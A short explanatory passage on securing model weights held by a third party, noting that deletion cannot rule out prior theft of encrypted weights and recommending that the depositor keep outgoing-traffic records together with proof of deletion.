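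Nobody can prove that a thief didn't copy the weights before they were deleted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep stolen encrypted weights until a way to decrypt them appears. Destroying every copy of the key removes the easiest way to do this, but a later break in the encryption would still expose the weights. The depositor should therefore ask for records of outgoing traffic along with proof of deletion, and keep them for as long as the model would be worth stealing.
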